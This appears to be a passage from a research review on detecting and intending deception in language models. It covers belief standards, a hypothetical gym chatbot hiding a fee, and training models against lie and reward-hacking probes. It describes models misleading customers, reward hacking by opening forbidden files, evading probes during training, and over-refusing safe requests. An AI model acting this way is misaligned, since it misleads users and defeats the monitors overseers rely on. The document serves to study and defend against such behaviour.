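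The verbaliser is a language model that has learned a lot about why people cheat and lie. Given an activation that encodes a broken rule and a false statement, it could supply a plausible motive that the target model doesn't represent. The checks on invented details don't address this, because they compare descriptions with the input text, which doesn't record the model's motives. The motive in the macro case is therefore a hypothesis. An auditor could test it by running the task again with every sign of a grader removed. If the model still added the false line, it would be less plausible that it was trying to fool a grader.

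## When would an activation pattern count as an intention?

Someone who says that a model wrote a false line to mislead a grader is claiming that the model believed the line was false and intended to mislead the grader. Whether an activation pattern counts as a belief or an intention depends on the criteria for each. This section starts with belief because every claim that a model lied assumes that the model believed its statement was false.

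### Four standards for a belief

A state can carry information about the world, or even represent it, without being a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't believe anything. Someone who falsely believes they are a head chef is making a mistake, while someone who only imagines being one is not. A belief is therefore a state that is defective if it is false.

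Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model's internal states may not meet this condition. Training selects those states only for how well they help to predict text, so a false picture of the world that predicted text perfectly would not count as an error. Post-training can change this if raters reward truthful answers, because the states are then also supposed to be true. But raters can only reward what looks true to them, so the same argument might imply that a chat model's states are supposed to match its raters' opinions.

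*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four practical standards for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. A typical truth probe, trained on simple true and false statements, has a mixed record on these standards.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions the model should know the answer to. Otherwise, its supposed beliefs couldn't help explain why it performs so well. Truth probes usually meet this requirement on statements like those in their training data. But when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts in earlier work, the accuracy of probes like Azaria and Mitchell's fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Even an accurate probe might be detecting a property other than truth that coincides with it on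 every settled question, such as being easy to verify online.

Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with each other. A probe that rates "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should give the same rating to "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should also work on sentences joined by "and". Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. For example, a probe shouldn't rate the number of stars in the Milky Way as both likely even and likely odd, though nobody knows which it is. Probes that misjudge negations fail this standard. Coherence is not sufficient either, because a probe trained to be consistent, as in CCS, could track the opinions of a character or of the general public, which can be just as consistent.

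Uniformity requires one way of reading the activations to work on every subject. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from comparisons of numbers to Spanish vocabulary, which is some evidence for uniformity. However, the direction that separated true from false differed between some closely related kinds of statement, such as plain and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. They include the standard mainly for practical reasons, since an auditor wants to read beliefs on subjects without labelled examples.

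To meet the use requirement, a model must draw on the representation when it chooses its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" made the model choose the newspaper, the model was probably using that representation. Marks and Tegmark's steering results are evidence of this kind, though a direction for likely rather than true text also had a large effect in their test. Researchers also need some idea of what a model is aiming at before they can say what counts as proper use of a belief, because a true belief helps an honest model give the right answer and a deceptive model avoid it.

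### Beliefs without an inner representation

All four standards treat a belief as something inside the model. This fits the representational view, on which a system believes something only if part of its internal structure stands for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended an interpretational view, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour when we treat it as a rational agent. Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's view. They allow that an explicit representation may be enough for a belief, but deny that one is necessary.

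Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't need an inner representation. They look for one because they think a language model's behaviour is poor evidence of belief. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for successful bets, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter every activation in a model, which they can't do with a person's brain.

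Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how much we can infer about a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers to different prompts. Some answers were probabilities, and others were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

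They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief in each case. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

Here, logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α and β are constants for that decision. For example, if β is 2 and α is log 4, a belief of 0.2 gives a 20% chance of "yes", a belief of one third gives 50%, and a belief of 0.5 gives 80%.

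Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers on new cases and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Their decisions also changed with the wording, and they often required more confidence when a prompt presented the same choice as a bet.

On Dennett's view, this is good evidence that the capable models had beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder got it without reading any activations. But nothing in their prompts gave the models a reason to hide what they believed. An auditor who suspects a model of lying can't simply take its answers as a guide to its beliefs.

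Dennett's view applies to intentions as well, so a model could have an intention that no probe can find. A probe works only if some pattern recurs in the activations. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may contain no representation of them, because it finds each one through a separate search of the possible moves. Similarly, a model might reliably mislead people when it benefits from doing so, but produce each deception through a different computation. Behavioural tests would reveal the aim, but a probe trained on some of the deceptions could miss others.

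Smith and colleagues suggest that reasoning carried out in activations, without text, might have some similarities to a chess search, though they don't think language models work just like one. On the representational view, a model that worked like a chess search would have a dangerous regularity in its behaviour but no intention to deceive. An operator would have to guard against that behaviour whether or not it counted as intentional.

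### Whose intention the activations represent

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a standard definition of intention from Cohen and Levesque, "choice with commitment". An agent that intends something, rather than just wishing for it, looks for a way to do it, rules out plans that conflict with it and keeps track of whether it is succeeding. It needn't intend every side effect it expects.

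*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains how a network trained only to predict text could come to represent intentions. In Andreas's account, an author's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, which leads to the text. A language model is trained only on the text, but it can predict the next word better if it infers what kind of author is writing. Andreas claims that models do infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models produce.

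Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both sets, even though they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear probe on the fifth token of a new article could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one type, 89% of what it wrote was that type's propositions. The network as a whole had no consistent view of the invented world. Andreas concludes that beliefs belong to the author a model is simulating, and not to the model.

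When a probe seems to detect an intention to deceive, the activations may represent the intention of the user or of a swindler in a story, so researchers have to show that the intention belongs to the assistant. Post-training makes this somewhat easier by giving the model one default character, whose aims may be fairly stable.

Even then, a state may be specific to one conversation rather than general to the model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. If a model's beliefs depend this much on what it has already written in a conversation, its intentions probably do too.

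### A definition that behaviour can test

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even though he knows the fire will.

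Leaving out some conditions, an agent following policy π intends to cause the outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

E[U] is the expected value of the result to the agent. Y must contain no more outcomes than necessary, which keeps side effects out. Steps on the way to a goal also count as intended. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the same idea to a game in which a player misrepresents its strength to avoid an attack. The player would be honest if the opponent were certain not to attack, so the player intends to prevent the attack.

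Ward and colleagues applied the definition to GPT-4 by editing a prompt so that an outcome was already certain and checking whether the reply changed. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that the first reply was aimed at getting the user medical help.

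The test can also give a strange result when applied mechanically. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. But an edit to a prompt rarely changes only one thing, and the extra sentence more likely made GPT-4 register what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm.

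### A hidden fee

Suppose a gym uses a chat model to sell memberships. The system prompt lists a membership price of £30 a month and a £60 joining fee for new members, and instructs the model to sell as many memberships as possible. A customer asks what it costs to join, and the model replies that membership is £30 a month. The reply is true, but the customer will probably conclude that there is nothing else to pay.

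The model may have left out the fee to get the sale. Suppose a sale is worth 10 points to it and a complete answer is worth 1. If it leaves out the fee, the chance of a sale is 80%, so its expected score is 8. If it mentions the fee, the chance falls to 40%, so its expected score is 4 + 1 = 5. Now suppose the customer would go on believing there was no fee whatever the model wrote. Mentioning the fee would then score 8 + 1 = 9, compared with 8 for leaving it out. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the model therefore intends the customer's false belief as a means to the sale.

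By contrast, if a model only values short answers, the customer's false belief is a side effect of leaving out the fee. If brevity is worth 2 points and nothing else matters, leaving out the fee scores 2 and mentioning it scores 0, whatever the customer believes.

An auditor can't observe these values directly but can change the conversation and see how the model responds. The table shows what each of three explanations of the original reply predicts.

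| Change to the conversation | The model misleads to get the sale | It habitually quotes only the monthly price | It overlooked the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer mentions knowing about the £60 fee | Discusses the fee | Quotes £30 a month | Discusses the fee |
| The customer wrongly believes the gym has dropped its £60 fee | Lets the mistake stand | Quotes £30 a month | Corrects the mistake |
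| The model gains nothing from a sale | Mentions the fee | Quotes £30 a month | Quotes £30 a month |
| The model may waive the fee | Offers to waive it | Quotes £30 a month | Mentions the fee |
| The customer will see the fee on the order form | Finds another way to play it down | Quotes £30 a month | Mentions the fee |

A customer who already knows about the fee makes a weak test, because mentioning the fee also reminds a model that had overlooked it, much as the extra sentence changed how GPT-4 treated the translation. A customer who wrongly believes that the fee is gone makes a better test, because the prompt still mentions the fee but the customer doesn't know that it applies. A model that had merely overlooked the fee should now correct the customer, while a model that intends the customer to hold the false belief should not.

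The model might also stay silent at that point because it habitually quotes monthly prices, so the auditor needs to remove the reward for the sale as well. If the model then mentions the fee, it probably left the fee out before to help make the sale. But it could also have learned in training to omit fees whenever a prompt mentions sales targets. The auditor should therefore make the sale worthless in several unfamiliar ways, for instance by stating in the prompt that the gym is full.

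Changing the model's options helps show why it deceives. If it offers to waive the fee as soon as it is allowed to, it was misleading customers only to get sales. If the order form will reveal the fee and the model calls it a refundable deposit, it has found another way to create a similar false belief. This is the strongest evidence that it aims to mislead, because a fixed habit would not adapt in this way.

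There would be good reason to consider an activation pattern to be this intention if it followed the same changes. It should be present when the customer's ignorance of the fee helps the sale and absent when the model has overlooked the fee. Removing it should make the model mention the fee, without making it forget the price or stop trying to sell. Adding it should make the model conceal the fee in whatever way the situation allows. A pattern that only ever made the model leave out the word "fee" would be part of a habit rather than an intention.

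### Deception with and without a strategy

The difference between a habit and an aim also applies to animals. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Mitchell and Thompson introduced in 1986 for deception by animals. Passive deception requires no action by the deceiver, as when a stick insect's body fools a predator. Conditioned deception is an innate or learned reaction to a cue. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and a dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it let out to play. Tactical deception happens because of the effect it will have on someone's beliefs, as when a poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold.

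A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably like the dog, in that it may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues warn against including such reflexes in tests of a detector of tactical deception.

Clear examples of tactical deception by a language model are hard to find because its beliefs and desires are both uncertain. Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from its actions. Nobody knows which drives, if any, to assume in a language model. People can also catch a liar whose actions contradict their words, but a model that only converses has no actions apart from its words.

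### Three problems with labels

Before researchers label an example as strategic deception, they have to rule out a conditioned response. They could test the dog by seeing whether it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, and they can test a model by varying the prompt, as in the gym example. Each behaviour needs a separate investigation, and the answer may differ between models.

Researchers also have to decide whether the model is playing a role. In one scenario from MASK, a secret service agent must tell the president whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent snapping to attention and keeping a steady gaze, as if writing fiction. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.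 The question may have suggested that answer, but Gemini had written the descriptions of the agent before being asked. The insider-trading scenario used to test Apollo's probes is ambiguous in the same way, since the prompt casts the model as a trading bot. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) goes further and questions whether "pretending" means anything for a system with no unique identity.

Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept saying so under most questioning, though strong contrary evidence could change its answer. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and after most MASK scenarios it identified itself as Gemini when told to stop role-playing. Gemini may therefore have been sincere when it claimed to be Qwen. If so, a researcher who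 labelled the claim a lie because Gemini normally gives a different answer would be training a detector on a mislabelled example.

### Five ways around the problems

Smith and colleagues consider five ways to get better examples, one of which is to label them using the model's chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is usually clear. But any deception the model doesn't write about is labeled honest, so researchers can't tell a detector of deception from a detector of written plans to deceive.

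Researchers can also fine-tune a model to have a known fault. Training it to lie may only give it a reflex, but they can instead train it on invented documents that present some claim as fact, and then have it deny the claim. They still have to check that the model came to believe the documents, using the same uncertain methods as for any other belief. Training it to hide the belief makes this check harder. Only a few beliefs affect other behaviour in ways that make them easier to confirm. One example is a model that denies knowing the user's gender but still adapts its replies to it.

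Researchers could also collect examples of deception that arises without prompting, for instance when agents cheat on coding tasks. An agent's actions can contradict its claims. But realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations, and much of the apparent deception may be a habit that training happened to reward. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it possible that no current model deceived strategically in natural settings. Claude Mythos Preview's false line about macros is a better candidate for strategic deception than most of their examples, although its motive is unconfirmed.

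A more optimistic approach is to train detectors on simple deception and hope they generalise to strategic deception. They might, and Smith and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but nobody can test this without reliable examples of strategic deception. A company is unlikely to delay a release over an alarm from a detector whose accuracy on the relevant cases is unknown.

The last of the five approaches changes the problem most. Like most of the lie detectors discussed so far, it looks for knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.

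### What a detector of falsehoods leaves out

Researchers who look for statements a model believes to be false don't need to establish what the model is trying to achieve. Examples are also much easier to produce, because a model can make such statements in a game or on request.

Researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and versions of all three labelling problems remain. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know that its answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. If a prompt changes a model's beliefs, an apparent lie can be a sincere statement. Role-play is hard to label for a different reason: one could count everything a fictional character says as false, even when the character is being honest within the story, or argue that fiction is neither true nor false.

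The larger problem is that some deception contains no falsehood, so a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods should not flag it. The gym's model told the customer only that membership costs £30 a month, and the loan-assessment model could likewise disadvantage applicants through harsher wording alone.

Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model afterwards and applying the detector to its answers. A model that misled someone with a true statement may then tell a lie that the detector can find. If someone asks the gym's model whether there is anything else to pay and it answers no, it has made a false statement about a fee listed in its system prompt. But if it answers that there is also a £60 joining fee, the auditor learns that the model could report the fee when asked, but not whether it left the fee out to mislead the customer. Finding that out still requires changing what the customer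 knows, what the model gains and what else the model could do.

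## What happens when a probe is used to train the model?

A developer whose probe detects lies could try to prevent them by lowering the model's reward for each reply the probe flags. Training would then discourage lies that human raters miss. This is most attractive where checking is slow, because a probe can score a reply much faster than a fact-checker can. The danger is that training can make the probe stop firing while the model continues to lie, which would leave the developer without a working detector. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

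### How much pressure each design puts on the probe

In the most indirect design, a detector helps label example replies before training starts and is not used again. Training can exploit the detector's mistakes only to the extent that they appear as patterns in the labels.

A second design scores new replies as the model writes them. A copy of the original model with frozen weights reads each reply, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The model in training can therefore get a better score only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own activations. It might still find wording that the probe scores wrongly.

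In the third design, the probe scores the activations of the model in training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two ways in which training can then lower the average penalty. If c is the penalty for a text and p is the probability that the model writes it, then

∇E[c] = E[c · ∇log p] + E[∇c]

Here, E is the average over the texts the model writes, and ∇ is the effect of a small change in each of the model's weights. The first term is the effect of making texts more or less likely, and the second is the effect of changing the penalty for the same text. Suppose half of a model's replies are deceptive, with a penalty of 3, and half are honest, with a penalty of 1. The average penalty is 2. If the model gives the deceptive reply only 20% of the time, the average falls to 1.4. If instead the penalty for the deceptive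 reply drops to 1, the average falls to 1 with no change in what the model writes.

With a frozen copy, the second term is always zero. A developer who scores the current model can also leave that term out and use the score only as a reward. The activations still shift as the weights change, but nothing pushes them directly towards a lower score. Including the second term puts the most pressure on the probe.

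Although using the frozen copy best protects the probe, it can't reveal a deception that the trained model planned but that left no trace in its words, which is part of the reason for reading activations. GLM has the same limitation when it reads Gemini's transcripts in AgentDecept.

### Labelling replies with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested the labelling design in a setting where raters prefer lies unless something alerts them to the lie. The dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with facts in a system prompt, a user's question, and a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. A reply counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the facts in the prompt.

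Cundy and Gleave trained a logistic regression probe on 5% of the data and used it to decide which of the remaining replies a more careful rater would check. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1, so a lie still scored higher than a truthful reply if the probe missed it.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting preferences in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of replies. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several replies of its own and favours those that score highest on a reward model trained on the labelled pairs. This lets the model discover kinds of reply that are not in the data.

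With DPO, the trained models lied in fewer than 25% of replies at realistic recall levels. With GRPO, the outcome depended heavily on the probe's recall. The models were mostly honest when recall was above 90%, but when it was below about 70%, they lied more than 85% of the time and almost always evaded detection by the probe used in training.

Judging by the rewards, the GRPO models must have learned to write the kinds of lie that the probe tended to miss. If a model couldn't predict which lies the probe would catch, a lie would score 2 − 3 × recall points on average. At 70% recall that is −0.1, well below the 1 point for the truth, and lying indiscriminately would score higher than telling the truth only if recall were under a third. When the reward model was better at predicting the labels, the probe needed higher recall to keep the trained model honest. More capable models may need better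 detectors for the same reason.

GRPO also limited how far the model could move. It maximised

reward − β · KL

where KL measures how much the model's probabilities for its replies have changed from those of a mostly honest reference model, and β sets how much such changes cost. With recall at about 70% and β below 0.05, some 90% of replies were undetected lies. As β increased, the share of lies fell towards zero. With recall at about 90%, β mattered much less. The limit works by keeping the model near an honest starting point, so it would offer little protection if the starting point were dishonest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that it is practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models now use ever lower values of β.

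The original Llama already lied in 22% of its replies on this dataset, so the DPO result is partly that training didn't make the model lie more. The evasive models were also easier to catch than their low detection rates suggest. In one GRPO model that lied 93% of the time, most lies scored below the alarm threshold, but many scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but raised more false alarms.

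Cundy and Gleave recommend this kind of training only if the detector's recall is above 90% on the relevant kind of data. Their probe reached that level at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the test examples were much like those it was trained on. A detector that performed as badly as those tested on Liars' Bench could not safely label data for GRPO.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

Fact-checking long answers is too expensive to repeat for every reply during reinforcement learning. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire replaced most of this fact-checking with probes on a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims in Gemma's answers with a web search, then trained the probes to predict Gemini's verdicts. Two probes located claims and flagged the doubtful ones. Gemma then had to maintain, retract or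 correct each flagged claim, and two more probes scored its retractions and corrections. Scoring a revision this way was about 90 times cheaper than using Gemini.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but most of that reduction depends on still running the probes after training. The trained model alone accounted for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting revisions into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which seems to prevent later errors, and the remaining 13 came from the revisions themselves. The complete system also used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts at each revision. With the same monitoring and inserted revisions, the original Gemma produced around 30% fewer hallucinations. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original, so it did not improve by avoiding factual claims.

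The reward probes still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among the 32 attempts, first with the frozen copy's activations and then with the trained model's own. The shares of successful corrections and retractions were almost the same with both. This result comes from a single run, and it tests whether the probes can rank revisions, which is easier than detecting a model that conceals something. In its blog post *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

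Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so a revision that exploited a weakness in Gemini's judgement would count as a success in both training and grading. The researchers checked many of the grades by hand to guard against this. The labels also mark claims as false whether or not Gemma represented them as false. The study is therefore evidence that a probe can keep working when used as a reward, but not that such rewards make a model less willing to lie.

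### Penalising a peek at the answers

A later Goodfire experiment penalised deliberate rule-breaking. Booth reported it for TIME in November 2026 in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, and Fel and colleagues' paper gives the full account. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers into an arithmetic expression that equalled a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target and included an instruction not to open a file that stated the exact number. A solution found after n attempts earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, so the reward fell from 1 at the first attempt to 0.85 at the fourth. The model could earn the full reward by opening the file or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

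Within ten updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%. Fel and colleagues then scored each run with a reward-hacking probe and gave a larger penalty to runs that scored high relative to other attempts at the same puzzle. Within about ten updates, the model almost stopped opening the file, and it solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without it.

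The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, although none of the models had trained on chess.

| Training on the number puzzles | Opened the chess file | Solved the chess puzzle without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99% | 1% |
| Penalised, probe on the model in training | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalised, probe on a separate frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

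The experiment gives less reason to prefer a probe to simpler methods. A developer could find every attempt to open a named file with a text search and penalise it directly. Fel and colleagues did not compare their method with such a penalty. They did compare it with discarding the runs in which the model opened the file, which worked in only one of three repetitions. One of their probe directions came from examples of cheating on ordinary software tasks, with no forbidden file, and it still worked. This suggests that a general signal of reward hacking could discourage kinds of cheating that nobody has listed.

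### Training through the model's own activations

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) used the design that puts the most pressure on the probe. They took two chat models that readily complied with harmful requests and trained them directly to lower a harmfulness probe's score. When the probe stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept complying, and their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Continually updating the probe as the models changed reduced harmfulness much further.

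They also applied the updating method to lies, using Qwen3-14B and probes trained on instructed deception. On 100 test prompts from MASK, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented evidence, while the trained one disputed the premise. The higher scores could reflect greater honesty or less willingness to play a role, since MASK's scenarios don't always distinguish between the two.

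The trained models almost never refused harmful requests outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it described as a "bomb dish", and many other replies were broken text. A probe's penalty indicates what to avoid without specifying what a good reply would be.

Libon and colleagues then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The new dishonesty probes had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. The researchers conclude that training on internal signals does not necessarily prevent later monitoring.

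Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and found that this holds for new probes but not for the original one. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, even when the training kept updating its own probe. A new probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. When the researchers used the same score only as a reward, the original probe stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. In the number puzzles, training directly through the score similarly reduced the original probe's balanced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.57, while the other methods left it at 0.87 to 0.90.

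Using the probe's score as a reward can also change behaviour more than Libon and colleagues' method does. With rewards from a frozen copy, harmfulness fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for their method. But a model can become less useful even when the probe works. These models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10%, and longer training produced moralising essays and repeated refusals.

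### Fitting a new probe afterwards

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, October 2025) had already found that new probes could still detect toxicity after this kind of training. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on toxic comments while penalising activations that a toxicity probe flagged. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new ones had AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.973, about the same as after fine-tuning without a penalty. However, this was a mild test, because the penalty reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%.

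Wehner and Fritz also tried the labelling design, using DPO. When they used a probe to choose the preferred replies, toxicity fell from 23% to 14%, and a new probe trained afterwards had an AUROC of 0.926. When they used a text classifier instead, toxicity fell to 11%, but a new probe reached only 0.770. Training without a probe can therefore also make a property harder for a probe to detect. Each result comes from a single run, so the comparison needs repeating.

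A new linear probe can miss information that remains in the model. Fel and colleagues suggest checking the original probe first, then a new linear probe, a nonlinear probe, other layers and finally a separate model. In an image classifier, they used a standard method to remove information about the background from one layer. Linear probes on that layer then performed close to chance, but a nonlinear probe still had an AUROC above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later. In some other runs, even the nonlinear probe failed, apparently because the layer no longer contained the information.

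Every new probe also needs new labels. People can label toxic text by reading it, but verified lies are hard to get, and even harder if training has taught the model to hide its beliefs better. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem in the number puzzles by testing their probes on transcripts from the original model, which the trained models read rather than wrote. The high scores mean the trained models still represent the original kind of cheating when they read it. They don't show that a probe would catch a new way of cheating that a trained model had found.

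### Penalising what a decision relies on

Sometimes no single reply shows the unwanted trait clearly enough for a probe to penalise. Preference training makes the chat model OLMo 3 more likely to abandon its answer when a user objects, although a judging model labelled fewer than 1% of the training examples sycophantic. The preferred replies came from a much more sycophantic model than the rejected ones, and OLMo apparently learned the trait from the overall difference between them. Fel and colleagues removed 30,000 examples that a sycophancy probe flagged, with little effect. Subtracting the probe's score from the reward did not reduce sycophancy without also losing the other benefits of training.

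What worked was a penalty on how much the model's preference relied on sycophancy:

penalty = (a · g)²

Here, a is the activation's position along the sycophancy direction, and g is how much the model's preference for one reply over the other changes per unit of movement in that direction. If a is 3 and g is 0.5, the penalty is 2.25. Reducing g to 0.1 lowers the penalty to 0.09 without changing a, so the model can still represent sycophancy as strongly as before. With this penalty, OLMo's sycophancy stayed near its level before preference training, and the model kept nearly all the gains on other tests. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe scored perfectly.

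This penalty comes closer to training a model's reasons than penalising suspicious replies does. A model may need to recognise flattery in order to avoid it, and this penalty still allows that. But training could also lower the penalty by shrinking a, which would remove the representation instead of its influence. That happened in some of the image experiments, so researchers have to check whether the representation or its influence has changed.

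### The dispute over training on internals

In a 2025 essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Libon and colleagues describe this as the view that developers should never use such signals in training. On this view, tools for reading activations remain independent evidence about the finished model only if they are kept out of training. Earlier work with text monitors supports the concern. Cundy and Gleave recount that when OpenAI researchers penalised chains of thought that revealed a plan to cheat, the model's written reasoning changed in ways that avoided triggering the monitor.

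The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in February 2026 that it is reasonable to study how to use a model's internals in training, and Libon and colleagues agree. Fel and colleagues add that ordinary training already puts indirect pressure on monitors, for instance when developers adjust rewards after seeing a model cheat. They argue that the failures they found are predictable and mostly detectable with the right probe, though they don't claim to have found every kind of failure. Booth notes that Goodfire has tested its technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it rents its interpretability tools to AI developers.

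Separating research from deployment resolves part of the disagreement. Using a probe to train a small model in a laboratory doesn't endanger any monitor that people rely on, and it is the only way to find out when probes fail. Doing the same to a model about to be released could damage one of the few checks on that model, and the evidence so far doesn't justify that risk when the probe is a lie detector.

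The benefit of training on a probe also has to be worth the risk. Methods that read only text did about as well or better on Apollo's deception tests, in AuditBench and for one kind of reward hacking. Where text gives the same signal, a developer can train on the text and keep the probe for monitoring.

Both sides can accept some form of held-out test. Cundy and Gleave recommend an additional monitor that isn't used for labelling, and Wehner and Fritz held out two probes trained on separate data. After DPO with labels from one probe, the held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.977 for the training probe. But probes trained on similar examples may fail together, and a developer who keeps retraining until a held-out probe stops firing has in effect trained on it. A text monitor or a behavioural test, such as changing what the gym's customer knows about the fee, would be a more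 independent check.

The lack of a flag from the probe is also weaker evidence of honesty after training. In the earlier example of a model that may be hiding a goal, the lack of a flag raised the probability that the model's denial was honest from 50% to 91%. If training on the probe had cut its recall from 90% to 50%, the probability would rise only to 66%. The developer would need a set of verified lies from the trained model to tell which figure applied.
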